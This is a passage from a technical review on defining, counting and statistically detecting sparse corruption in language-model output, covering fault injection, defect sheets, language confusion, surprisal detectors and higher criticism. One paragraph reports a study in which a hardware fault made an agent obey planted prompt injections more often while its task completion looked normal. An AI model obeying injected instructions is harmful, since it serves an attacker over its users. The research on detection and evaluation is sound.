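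Most faults were harmless by this definition. Under memory faults, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell to about 87% of its normal level in Qwen2.5-7B and 91% in Falcon3-7B. Distorted text appeared in 13.28% of outputs under memory faults and in 0.89 to 1.21% under computational faults. Subtly wrong outputs outnumbered distorted ones in every case except Qwen under memory faults. In the other cases, a search for visibly broken text would therefore miss most failures, though many of the missed failures would count as wrong answers rather than corruption.

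The type of failure depended on which bit flipped. Some bits of a stored number set its scale, and others set its finer digits. In one common 16-bit format, flipping the highest scale bit can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flips in the two highest bits caused most of the distorted outputs, and flips in the finer digits caused none. Subtly wrong outputs came from flips in a wider range of bits.

A fault classed as "masked" can still damage the output, because a response with the right answer may contain a broken sentence. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a stricter rule that counts any changed token as an error, even if the change in wording is harmless. They tested six small models by flipping bits in the working data of GPU instructions. With one fault per run, an average of 78.3% of runs were unaffected, and the other 21.7% either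 crashed or produced different text. For most bit positions, crashes were far more common than silent changes, and a crash can be noticed without a detector.

Multiple-choice benchmarks can miss some of these faults. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected single-bit faults at different stages of generation. Phi-3.5-mini scored 85.20% on ARC, a set of science questions, both without faults and with memory faults injected after the first token. The first token contained the answer, so later damage could not affect the score. Across all their tests, the largest loss of accuracy was about five percentage points. They also noticed that one model, from DeepSeek, sometimes switched from English to Chinese, but did not report how often. This resembles the Claude symptom.

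Corruption can appear in more ways in agents, because a program has to carry out what they write. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) tested three models in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, flipping two bits of one weight in each faulty run. In a set of multi-step tasks, between 1.3% and 11.3% of faulty runs ended with the model repeating a single token until it reached its length limit, and none of these runs recovered. Qwen3.6-27B also made malformed tool calls, commands the software could not execute, but still completed the task in 24.4% of those cases.

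Mean output length did reveal the damage in this case. On a test of smart-home commands, faults lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 75.6% to 71.4% but raised its mean output length by 51.3%. Repetition loops accounted for 96% of the extra tokens across the three sets of tasks. A loop that runs to the length limit can add thousands of tokens, so a few are enough to move the mean, whereas a single malformed word has almost no effect on length.

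Other faults left the text fluent and the commands valid but made the agent take the wrong action, for example by misreading a number. One fault had made Qwen3.6-27B obey a prompt injection, which is an instruction an attacker plants in material the agent reads. Rubey and colleagues ran the model with this fault on the whole benchmark. Attacks succeeded 43% of the time, up from 31% without the fault, and the model completed 58% of ordinary tasks, up from 56%. A developer who checked only task completion would have had no reason to reject the damaged model. However, they had chosen this fault because it was harmful, and random faults changed the attack success rate very little on average.

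## What should count as a defect?

The fault-injection studies in the previous section counted failures in incompatible ways. Sun and colleagues ignored any damage that left the final answer right, while Chai and colleagues counted every changed token. Industrial inspectors avoid this problem by agreeing on a written definition of a defect before inspecting anything.

A defect is one instance of a fault on the written list, and a defective unit is an item with at least one defect. Suppose one response in a batch of 100 contains 40 malformed words and the other 99 are clean. The batch has 40 defects but only one defective response. If 40 responses had one malformed word each, the batch would still have 40 defects, but 40 users would have received a damaged answer.

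Inspectors also sort defects by severity. A critical defect could hurt someone, a major defect is likely to make the product fail or become much less useful, and a minor defect departs from the standard but has little effect on use. In a model's output, a garbled digit in a drug dose would be critical, a syntax error that stops a program from running would be major, and a stray character in an otherwise readable word would be minor. Sorting defects this way lets a buyer tolerate a few minor defects but no critical ones.

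### Choosing the unit

Inspectors of text can count broken tokens, sentences or lines, whole responses, or whole sessions, where a session is a full conversation or one run of an agent. The choice changes the reported rate enormously. Let p be the chance that a token is broken, and suppose for now that tokens break independently. A token is sound with probability 1 − p, so all L tokens of a text are sound with probability (1 − p)^L, and

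share of texts with at least one broken token = 1 − (1 − p)^L

The table applies this to an invented rate of one broken token in 100,000.

| Unit | Assumed length in tokens | Share that is defective |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 1 | 0.001% |
| Sentence or line | 25 | 0.025% |
| Response | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Session of 20 responses | 20,000 | 18% |

To keep defective sessions below 1%, the model could break only about one token in two million.

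Each unit has drawbacks. A token rate allows a fair comparison between long and short outputs, but one malformed word can span several tokens, and people don't read output token by token. Sentences help to locate the damage, but a repetition loop may have no punctuation to mark where sentences end. A session is closest to what a user experiences, especially with an agent, but it takes a long time to inspect, and one corrupted response becomes part of the context for the next. The response is usually the best compromise. Its main weakness is that longer responses have more chances to go wrong. In the example above, an intervention that doubled the length of answers from 500 to 1,000 tokens would double the share of defective ones, even if the rate per token stayed the same. Inspectors should therefore also record lengths.

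### When broken tokens come in bursts

The assumption that errors are independent fits text poorly. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, point out that people who sample translations always assume errors are independent and evenly spread, and that neither is true. Some errors occur only because another error triggered them. This also happens in a language model's output, because the model continues from its own broken text.

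A more general formula handles bursts. If every response has L tokens, the average response contains pL broken ones. If m is the average number of broken tokens in a defective response, then

share of defective responses = pL / m

This holds however the broken tokens are arranged. When they are rare and independent, m is barely above 1 and about 1% of responses are defective, as before. If they come in bursts of 20, with one burst per defective response, the share falls to 0.05%, or one response in 2,000. If corruption always ruins a whole response, the share falls to one in 100,000. Independent corruption therefore produces close to the highest share of defective responses possible for a given token rate.

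Conversely, estimating the token rate from the response rate gives too low a figure if broken tokens are assumed to be independent. If 1% of 1,000-token responses are defective and each defective response contains a burst of 20 broken tokens, the token rate is one in 5,000, which is 20 times the rate that independence would suggest. A report should give both rates, or one rate and the average number of broken tokens per defective response.

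### Pass rates for language confusion

Research on language confusion, in which a model answers in the wrong language or mixes languages, shows how much the unit matters. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) defines two pass rates. The line-level pass rate is the share of responses in which every line is in the right language. The word-level pass rate is the share of responses with no wrong-language word, counted only among responses that passed at line level. This restriction separates the two faults, because most lines in the wrong language would otherwise also count as word errors.

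Suppose that 40 of 1,000 responses contain a line in the wrong language, and that 48 of the other 960 contain a wrong-language word. The line-level pass rate is 96%, and the word-level pass rate among the remaining 960 is 95%. The share of fully clean responses is the product of the two rates, 91.2%. Marchisio and colleagues combine the rates with a harmonic mean, which gives 95.5% here, so their combined figure is not the share of clean responses.

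A line-level check can miss localized corruption. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) reports that Llama3-8B often switched language for whole lines, mostly to English, while Llama3.1-8B almost always passed the line-level check. But *TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B putting Ukrainian words into a Korean answer.

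Choo and colleagues tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Their "word pass rate" is the share of words that pass, whereas the earlier definition used the share of responses. On average 99.92% of words passed, but only 96.68% of responses had no failing word. Dividing the word failure rate (0.08%) by the response failure rate (3.32%) suggests that about 2% of the words in a failing response were wrong, if failing and clean responses were of similar length.

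An intervention can improve one rate and worsen the other. Choo and colleagues fine-tuned the models with several methods. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, cut the share of failing responses from 3.32% to 1.69% but raised the share of failing words from 0.08% to 0.28%, because the responses that still failed contained much more text in the wrong language. Their own method, which adjusts the model only at the point where a wrong language begins, lowered both rates, to 0.81% of responses and 0.02% of words.

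These results treat English words as neutral, because English abbreviations, technical terms and headings are common in other languages. When Choo and colleagues also counted English as an error, 17.69% of words and 36.73% of responses from the original models failed. If errors occurred independently, responses would have to be about two words long to produce both figures, so the errors must have been heavily clustered, with roughly half the words in an affected response in English. One exclusion rule changed the share of defective responses elevenfold, so a published rate is almost impossible to interpret without a list of its exclusions.

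### Marking and weighing errors

Translation evaluators have a detailed system for describing faults in text, called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The evaluator marks the span that contains an error, then assigns a type and a severity. The types form a hierarchy with seven broad groups, such as accuracy, which contains mistranslation, omission and addition. Users pick the types they need and add others. They also decide in advance how much text to evaluate as a unit, from part of a sentence to a collection of documents, according to the summary in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021).

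Lommel and colleagues describe the usual severity levels and weights.

| Severity | Weight | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | A matter of preference, or not the translator's fault |
| Minor | 1 | Limited effect on how usable, clear or reliable the text is |
| Major | 5 | Seriously affects understanding or use, or appears in a prominent place |
| Critical | 25 | Makes the whole text unfit for its purpose, or risks serious harm |

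The simplest score is

penalty = sum of (number of errors × severity weight × type weight)

score = 100 − 100 × penalty / number of words

With all type weights set to 1, a 2,000-word sample with six minor and two major errors has a penalty of 16 and a score of 99.2. If the pass mark is 99, which allows ten penalty points per 1,000 words, the sample passes.

This score is another average, so it dilutes rare damage in the same way as perplexity. One critical error in an otherwise clean 5,000-word sample lowers the score by only half a point, to 99.5, so the sample would pass. Many users of MQM therefore fail any sample with a critical error, whatever its score. The weights also vary. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (2025) gives the usual penalty for a critical error, such as text left untranslated, as 25 points, but *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality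 Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) used 10, after finding that, of the weight sets it tried, 1, 5 and 10 gave the most stable rankings. For sparse corruption, reporting a separate count for each severity is safer, since a weighted total can hide a critical defect among many minor ones.

Lommel and colleagues also warn against scoring small samples. They cite earlier work showing that a rating needs more than 200 sentences, about 3,400 words, to become reasonably stable. They consider a score based on fewer than about 250 words invalid unless the sample is the entire text. One reason is that a short sample may contain no errors, or several, by chance. The other is that trained linguists disagree about where an error begins and ends, what type it is and how much it matters. In *Multi-Dimensional Machine Translation Evaluation* (2024), a check with two further annotators on 100 pieces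 of text gave correlations of only 0.57 for fluency, 0.54 for accuracy and 0.34 for style.

For small samples they recommend statistical quality control, the methods factories use to judge a large batch from a few items. These methods give the risk of rejecting a good batch and the risk of accepting a bad one, rather than a quality rating. This suits language models, because an inspector may read all of a 200-word answer but wants to draw a conclusion about the millions of answers nobody will read. Inspectors should also find it easier to agree on corruption than on translation quality. Lommel and colleagues make an exception for "very trivial mechanical spelling errors", and a Cyrillic word in an English recipe is about as clear, though broken syntax is harder to agree on.

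### Separating corruption from the intended effect

Agreeing on what counts as a defect is hardest when the intervention is meant to make the text look damaged. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) steered models to imitate aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases and often drop words such as "the" and "is". People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but convey little. The researchers built each steering direction from transcripts of patients and of healthy speakers, then gave the steered models prompts such as a request to tell the story of Cinderella.

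Two experts then labelled 272 answers from seven older models. They separated speech that a patient might produce from "model scrambles", which are failures no human speaker would produce. One scramble consisted of the word "Question", 171 line breaks, "yes" and "no". Another ended in a long run of "okay" and "ok".

| Target of steering | Model scrambles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broca's aphasia | 37 of 90 | 41% |
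| Aphasia in general | 25 of 91 | 27% |
| Wernicke's aphasia | 15 of 91 | 16% |

For Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia, an answer counts as a scramble if either expert labeled it one. The form for aphasia in general had no such label, so the 25 scrambles counted there come from the experts' comments.

Across all the answers the experts agreed 80% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

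κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A kappa of 0.76 is good, but it covers every label, including the distinctions between types of aphasia. The published counts for the Broca and Wernicke answers can also be used to calculate kappa for the simpler question of whether an answer is a scramble. Of the 179 answers that both experts labelled, 22 were called scrambles by both, 27 by only the first expert, and two by only the second. That gives a kappa of only about 0.52. The second expert labelled all 27 of those answers as a type of aphasia, usually Broca's.

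The defect rate therefore depends on how the researchers combine the experts' labels. It is 29% if one expert's label is enough and 12% if both must agree. Sixteen of the 37 Broca scrambles also count as successful steering, because the other expert recognised Broca's aphasia in them. The scramble rate for Broca's aphasia may be high partly because its fragments closely resemble a model's failures.

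The study did well to measure agreement using the second expert's labels from before the two compared notes. Afterwards, that expert changed 46 labels, all to match the first expert's. Using the revised labels would have raised the agreement to 96%. The decision to drop 18 answers with fewer than 20 characters, eight of them empty, is less suitable for counting defects. Counting all 18 as corrupted would raise the overall share of answers counted as corrupted from 28% to 33%.

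An earlier step in the same study shows how to write an exclusion. To collect examples of scrambles, the researchers gave a judge model five faults to look for: stray brackets, repeated tokens, loops of word fragments, stock AI phrases and repeated sentences. The instructions exempted an ordinary three-dot ellipsis but not four or more dots. The researchers also told the judge to ignore any repetition that seemed to serve a human purpose, such as hesitation or emphasis, so "I I I just couldn't remember" would pass. A linguist and a clinician reviewed what the judge had flagged.

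The same approach works for other interventions. The researcher describes the intended effect, collects real text that has it, and counts a feature as a defect only if a competent writer of that kind of text would not have written it. For example, in a model steered towards formality, a malformed word is a defect but formal phrasing is not. Without such instructions, a judge can fail badly. Later in the study, a different judge model given the class names but no definitions identified only two of the 52 scrambles among the Broca and Wernicke answers.

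### Automatic definitions of degenerate text

Most steering papers use a fixed rule instead of readers. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, steered the tense and aspect of verbs. They called an output degenerate if it had no verb or was too repetitive, for example if at least 25% of its words or 20% of its four-word sequences were repeats. They subtracted degenerate outputs from the successes, so a repetitive sentence earned no credit even if its tense was right. Pletenev's rule is much more lenient because it requires half of the four-word sequences to be repeats.

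*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* also includes an automatic check, used in a separate experiment from the expert labelling. A text passes if a standard compression program cannot shrink it to less than a quarter of its length, which rules out long loops, and at least 80% of its non-space characters belong to words on an English word list. Choo and colleagues fail any word containing a character outside the target language's character set. These rules give the following results for the invented prose examples from the first section, each treated as a complete output.

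| Example | Verb and repetition rule | Compression and word list | Character set |
|---|---|---|---|
| "on weekdays, on weekdays, on weekdays" | Flagged | Passed | Passed |
| "for ten seconds and then" | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| "a glass of вода" | Passed | Passed | Flagged |
| "the new parkiloning rules" | Passed | Flagged | Passed |
| "She the letter before had to sent." | Passed | Passed | Passed |

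No rule flags more than one example, and two examples pass all three. The results also depend on length. The word list flags "parkiloning" because the word makes up over a quarter of a short sentence, but the same word in a long paragraph would pass. The repetition rule's limit of 25% repeated words suits the single sentences that Klerings and colleagues studied, but any good answer of several hundred words would exceed it by repeating words like "the" and "of". A threshold designed for one unit of text needs fresh testing before it is used on another.

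Some side effects fall outside all of these definitions. When Klerings and colleagues steered a model towards the present tense, a sentence about a sunset became one about a 25-year-old vegetarian. Such a change of topic needs its own measure. Separate measures are more informative in general, because a single "degenerate" rate does not show which fault occurred. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a study of steering models towards particular human values, reports average length, repetition and gibberish separately.

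### A sample defect sheet

The sheet below is an illustration for an invented case, in which a company steers a help assistant to answer in Hindi by default.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Unit | One response, read to the end. Readers also mark each broken span and record the response's length. |
| Repetition loop | The same phrase or sentence three or more times, with no purpose a human writer would have |
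| Truncation | An empty response, or one that stops mid-sentence before the length limit |
| Wrong script | A character from outside Devanagari, Latin and ordinary symbols, or two scripts mixed within a word |
| Malformed word | A string that is not a word, name, abbreviation or recognised technical term |
| Broken syntax | A sentence that a fluent reader cannot parse, or code that the relevant program cannot parse |
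| Critical | The defect could cause physical, financial or legal harm, or makes the whole response unusable |
| Major | The reader cannot recover the meaning of a sentence, or the code does not run |
| Minor | The meaning is clear despite the defect |
| Exclusions | Hindi itself, stiff or unusual style, factual errors, changes of topic, and text the user asked the model to repeat |
| Counting | A response with several defects counts once, at the highest severity, and readers record the number of defects separately |
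| Disagreement | Two readers label alone before they confer. The report gives their kappa for "defective or not", and the rate under both the either-reader and both-readers rules. |

Definitions like these still leave doubtful cases, so the sheet needs rulings on examples.

| Borderline case | Ruling |
|---|---|
| The whole answer is in good English | No defect. The steering failed, which is a separate count. |
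| "Wi-Fi" in Latin letters in a Hindi sentence | No defect |
| A Hindi word with its last two letters in Latin script | Wrong script, minor if readable |
| "बहुत बहुत धन्यवाद" ("thank you very much", literally "much much thanks") | No defect. Hindi often doubles words for emphasis. |
| The answer stops at the length limit | No defect. Generate the response again with a higher limit. |
| A garbled digit in the dose of a medicine | Malformed word, critical |
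| A correct answer followed by a page of one repeated symbol | Repetition loop, major |

Readers should try the sheet on a small pilot batch that does not count towards the result. If their kappa is low, the cases they disagreed on show which definitions need another example. The wording has to stay fixed after the pilot, because a ruling added during the real inspection would hold later responses to a different standard. If a new case forces a change, the readers need to relabel the earlier responses.

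## How can a corrupted passage be detected inside fluent text?

No single detector finds every form of corruption. A character rule finds a Thai letter in an English answer but misses a repetition loop, and a repetition count does the opposite. Inspectors therefore need several detectors. Some of these score every token or sentence, and inspectors must convert those scores into a verdict on the whole text. The table is a rough guide based on how each detector works, not on measured rates.

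| Detector | Usually catches | Usually misses | Common false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character rule | Letters from the wrong script | Any fault written in the expected alphabet | Names, quotations, formulas |
| Spelling check | Malformed words | Loops, truncation, real words in the wrong order | Names, jargon, new words |
| Code parser | Broken syntax in code | Code that parses but does the wrong thing | Deliberate fragments, pseudocode |
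| Repetition count | Loops | Every other form | Lists, song lyrics, repetitive code |
| High surprisal | Wrong-script and malformed words, much broken syntax | Loops | Rare names, unusual style, the intended effect |
| Low surprisal over a window | Loops | Short, isolated faults | Stock phrases, famous quotations |
| Judge model | Potentially any form | Small faults in long texts | Matters of style, harmless oddities |

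The first four need no language model and cost almost nothing, so a researcher can run them on every output.

### Rules for characters, words and code

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* flags a word in a Latin-script language if any of its characters falls outside that script's range in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. This catches even a Cyrillic "а" inside an English word, which looks identical to the Latin letter and which a human reader would miss. But it can't catch a stray Spanish word in an English sentence. That would require identifying the language of single words, which off-the-shelf tools did not support. Language models did it with an F1 score of only 79 to 86 out of 100 in tests from 2023. (F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares: the flags that are correct, and the targets that the detector finds.)

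Spelling checks miss broken syntax because the words are real. Parsers can detect it more reliably in code than in prose. A Python parser rejects "for item in items) print(item)", but most English parsers produce some analysis of any string of words, so they give no clear pass or fail. A truncated answer also passes most of these checks, but a program can look for a missing full stop at the end or check whether the model stopped before the length limit.

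### Repetition counts

Exact repetition rules can miss loops with small variations. One check in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) flags an output when a unit of 8 to 120 characters repeats at least four times in a row at the end. It misses the running example, "The museum opens at nine on weekdays, on weekdays, on weekdays, on weekdays", by one character because the last copy has no comma. *LoopGuard* (2026) instead requires a low type-token ratio, high compressibility and an output close to the maximum length. This combination should give few false alarms, but it misses any loop that the model escapes.

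In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) measured how well such rules work. They used three unsteered models to sample ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts, with up to 4,096 tokens per response. They set each detector's threshold so that at most 5% of healthy responses in a separate validation set triggered an alarm. The table shows the share of looping responses each detector caught in new text, where 1.8% to 5.6% of healthy responses triggered a false alarm.

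| What the detector measures | Apertus-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent tokens that also occur shortly before | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Repeated short sequences in recent text | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| Earlier occurrences of the latest short sequence | 99% | 81% | 91% |
| Low average surprisal in recent text | 100% | 94% | 98% |

These loops were easy to find because a response counted as looping only if it kept repeating until it hit the length limit. A rule based only on length therefore separated looping responses from healthy ones almost perfectly. A response that looped for a while and then stopped counted as healthy. The first two detectors also used windows of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, and a short loop would fill only a small part of one. The results therefore give little evidence about whether the detectors would catch a phrase repeated four times in an otherwise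 good answer.

De Negri and colleagues also trained probes, which compute a weighted sum of the model's activations at each token. The probes raised their first alarm before the loop began, early enough to stop the model or sample again, in more than half of the looping responses from Apertus and Llama but fewer than 40% of those from Mistral. Steering changes the same activations that a probe uses, so a probe trained on the unmodified model might react to the steering itself and would need to be recalibrated.

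### Surprisal in both directions

Surprisal under the unmodified model can reveal faults that no written rule covers. A wrong-script character or malformed word usually has very high surprisal. So does a premature ending, if the calculation includes the end-of-text token.

Loops have low surprisal. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) gave a model a passage that repeated "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place" and recorded the probability of each next token. The probabilities quickly rose to near their maximum and stayed there. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) also found unexpectedly low perplexity in degenerate text. A detector that flags only high surprisal would therefore miss a loop and score it as better than the text around it.

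The detector therefore needs two thresholds, applied to different lengths of text. A single token with very high surprisal is suspicious, but very low surprisal suggests a loop only when it continues over a long run of tokens, since individual tokens are often predictable in normal text. For example, "of" is almost certain after "the United States". The low-surprisal signal also arrives late. In experiments by De Negri and colleagues, the median first alarm came about 350 to 950 tokens after the loop started, because surprisal falls only once the model is repeating an earlier cycle.

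Detection also depends on which part of the output the researcher scores. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* measures surprisal over only the first 50 tokens, so that answers of different lengths are comparable. One steering method in that study lengthened answers to about 1,000 tokens, so the measurement covered about 5% of each and could miss corruption, which often builds up later.

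Other recent detectors learn to recognize unusual text. Some compare a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside a model, with those of normal tokens. *SIM* (2026) notes that some errors are hard to detect this way, such as "is" in place of "am", because the two words have very similar embeddings. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, trained a model to mark which words an AI had edited in human writing. They labeled the changed words by aligning each original with its edited version, but the finished detector needs only the edited text. It scored an edited word higher than an unedited one 88.5% of the time. MixDetect was built to find AI edits, which are usually fluent, but the same method might work for corruption if the model were trained on pairs of clean and deliberately damaged text.

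### Asking a judge to mark spans

A judge model can look for any fault that its instructions describe. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) asked six models to mark factual and stylistic errors in short reports, mistakes in translations, and propaganda techniques in news articles. They checked 216 of the marks on reports and news articles by hand and judged 49.5% of them correct. Paid human annotators did no better on the reports, where 45% of 108 marks were correct. The models tended to flag too much, including stray markup and harmlessly rounded numbers, and sometimes marked a passage while explaining that it was fine.

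Human and model annotators probably both miss many errors, too. The model marks that the researchers judged correct overlapped with human marks by only 24%, so each group found errors that the other had not marked. Without written guidelines, the F1 score of Llama 3.3 fell from 0.20 to 0.11. Annotating 1,000 texts cost $3.60 with o3-mini and about $500 with human annotators. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

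It seems easier to decide whether a text contains an error than to say exactly where the error is. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that even human annotators' error spans matched each other with an F1 of at most 0.51. But one of its four models, Qwen3.5-397B, agreed with the humans on which segments were error-free more closely than the humans agreed with each other. De Negri and colleagues found a similar gap when they used Claude Sonnet 5 to label loops. Human reviewers confirmed 97% to 99% of its judgments that a response was looping, but kept the starting point it had marked in only 74% to 92% of those cases.

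The judge's verdict on whether a whole response is corrupted is probably more reliable than the spans it marks, but the spans help a human reader check the verdict. The judge should quote the suspect text word for word so that a program can confirm that the quotation appears in the output. Judges may struggle to detect this corruption because it is rare, and the models in the 2026 translation study struggled most with the rarer kinds of error.

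### Turning sentence scores into p-values

Surprisal gives a score for every token or sentence, but many sentences in a long text will look slightly odd by chance. Kashtan and Kipnis (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, therefore test each sentence separately, then test whether the whole text contains more odd sentences than chance would produce.

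The first step compares each sentence with sentences that the unmodified model wrote. Its p-value is the probability that such a sentence would have surprisal at least as high. One way to estimate it is

p = (1 + number of baseline sentences with surprisal at least as high) / (1 + number of baseline sentences)

For example, if four of 999 baseline sentences have surprisal at least as high as the tested sentence, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. Kashtan and Kipnis compare only sentences of the same length, because later tokens are easier to predict, which lowers the average surprisal of longer sentences. A researcher can also look for loops by computing a second p-value for unusually low surprisal and doubling the smaller of the two.

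If the modified model writes like the baseline, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. An excess of small p-values means that some sentences differ from the baseline, but not necessarily that they are corrupt. For example, steering a model towards formal writing might make every sentence differ from the baseline. A fairer baseline would then be the unmodified model's output when prompted to write formally, although prompted and steered text may still differ.

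### Four ways to combine the p-values

Suppose the ten sentences of an answer have these p-values, sorted from smallest to largest: 0.007, 0.012, 0.24, 0.35, 0.48, 0.56, 0.67, 0.78, 0.88 and 0.96. The two sentences with the smallest p-values look odd, and the other eight look normal.

The simplest method is to average the scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution, each p-value corresponds to a number of standard deviations above or below the baseline mean. The average of the ten is only 0.16 standard deviations above that mean, because the eight normal sentences dilute the effect of the two odd ones.

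Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the p-values:

F = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Small p-values contribute much more to F than large ones. If nothing is wrong, F follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. Here F is 28.0, which is below the 31.4 threshold for significance at the 5% level.

A third option, the Bonferroni correction, takes only the smallest p-value and multiplies it by the number of sentences, because each sentence is another chance to find a low value. This gives 10 × 0.007 = 0.07, slightly above the 5% threshold.

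Higher criticism instead asks whether there are too many small p-values. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, trace the idea to a story told by the statistician John Tukey. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey's statistic measures the gap between the observed and expected shares in standard deviations, and here it is −0.43. Donoho and Jin extended this by checking every cutoff, not just 5%, and keeping the largest result:

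HC = largest value of √n × (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎ × (1 − p₍ᵢ₎))

Here p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest p-value, and i usually runs up to n/2. i/n is the share of p-values at or below p₍ᵢ₎, and p₍ᵢ₎ is the share expected by chance.

| i | p₍ᵢ₎ | i/n | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.1 | 3.53 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.2 | 5.46 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.5 | 0.13 |

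The largest value is 5.46, at i = 2. Ten random p-values would produce a maximum at least this large about 3.6% of the time, so higher criticism is the only one of the four methods that gives a significant result at the 5% level.

| Method | Result | Probability of a result this extreme by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.16 standard deviations | 31% |
| Fisher's method | 28.0 | 11% |
| Smallest p-value with Bonferroni correction | 10 × 0.007 | 7% at most |
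| Higher criticism | 5.46 | 3.6% |

The example is built to favour higher criticism, with two odd sentences, neither quite odd enough to be detected alone. If the smallest p-value were 0.001, the Bonferroni correction would give 0.01, which would be enough for detection. Fisher's method is better when many sentences are each slightly odd.

Higher criticism also produces a list of suspect sentences, made up of every sentence up to the i that gave the largest value, which here means the first two. Some of these may be uncorrupted, because the method tests for corruption in the text as a whole.

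One tiny p-value can make the higher criticism statistic huge by chance, which forces the alarm threshold up. Donoho and Jin (2015) simulated this effect for n = 1,000 scores in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*. They needed a threshold of about 10.1 to limit false alarms to 1%, but only 3.95 when they ignored p-values below 1/n.

Kashtan and Kipnis use a variant that replaces p₍ᵢ₎ with i/n in the denominator and searches only the smallest quarter of the p-values. This means the i-th result can never exceed √(i / (1 − i/n)). For a text of 50 sentences, that limit is 1.01 for i = 1 and 2.09 for i = 4, while their simulations put the 5% threshold at about 2.1. The test therefore needs at least five sentences with low p-values to reach the threshold, however corrupted any one of them is. This is reasonable for finding an editor's scattered changes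 but unsuitable for finding one corrupted sentence. A researcher looking for corruption should also check the smallest p-value and correct for running two tests.

### When a sparse signal can be found

Averages fail to detect sparse signals. The sum of n independent scores, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of √n. If k of the scores are each raised by a moderate amount μ, the sum rises by kμ. When k is much smaller than √n, which is 100 for 10,000 scores, this rise is too small to distinguish from the noise.

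Donoho and Jin worked out when other methods can still succeed. In their model, the scores are independent and normally distributed, a share n^(−β) of them is affected, and each affected score is higher by

μ = √(2r × ln n)

Here β lies between ½ and 1, and a larger β means a rarer signal. The strength r lies between 0 and 1. As n grows, detection becomes possible if r is above this boundary:

- β − ½, when β is between ½ and ¾
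- (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is between ¾ and 1

Above the boundary, the error rates of higher criticism tend to zero, even when r and β are unknown. Every method fails below the boundary. Fisher's method fails throughout this range of β. The largest single score works as well as higher criticism when β is at least ¾, but needs a stronger signal when β is lower.

The table applies these formulas to an example with 10,000 scores. The last column shows how little the sum of all the scores moves when the signal is just strong enough for higher criticism to detect.

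| Affected scores | Minimum effect for higher criticism | Minimum effect for the largest score | Rise in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.35 | 1.58 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 0.08 |

All effects are in standard deviations. Higher criticism outperforms the largest score only in the first row, where the signal is sparse but not extremely rare.

The boundary is exact only in the limit of infinitely many scores, and real samples can be far from that limit. In one weak-signal case that Donoho and Jin calculated, the expected signal was 1.64 standard deviations with a million scores and 2.29 with ten billion. Both are below the 2.50 or so that noise alone would typically produce. *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling* (2024), which applies higher criticism to token-level scores, also suggests that the theoretical advantage may appear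 slowly as the sample grows. A researcher should therefore estimate the method's power by simulation at the planned sample size.

The other assumptions are easier to relax. According to *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021), higher criticism also reaches the boundary in many problems where the scores are not normal. It is unclear whether this extends to several scores per item, such as a surprisal, a repetition count and a judge's rating for each sentence. Strong dependence between scores is a more serious problem, and sentences in one text are not independent. Kashtan and Kipnis expect this dependence to be mostly short-range, which should do little harm, but they recommend setting the threshold from complete documents written by the original model rather than from theory.

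Very large effects are easier to find. The largest of 10,000 normally distributed scores is typically around √(2 ln 10,000), or 4.3, standard deviations above the mean, so a score well beyond that stands out by itself. The broken token in the earlier illustration had 12 nats of extra surprisal, which is 4.8 times the standard deviation of 2.5 nats. But good text contains rare names, which give real surprisal a longer upper tail than a normal distribution, so the token would stand out less clearly than this comparison suggests.

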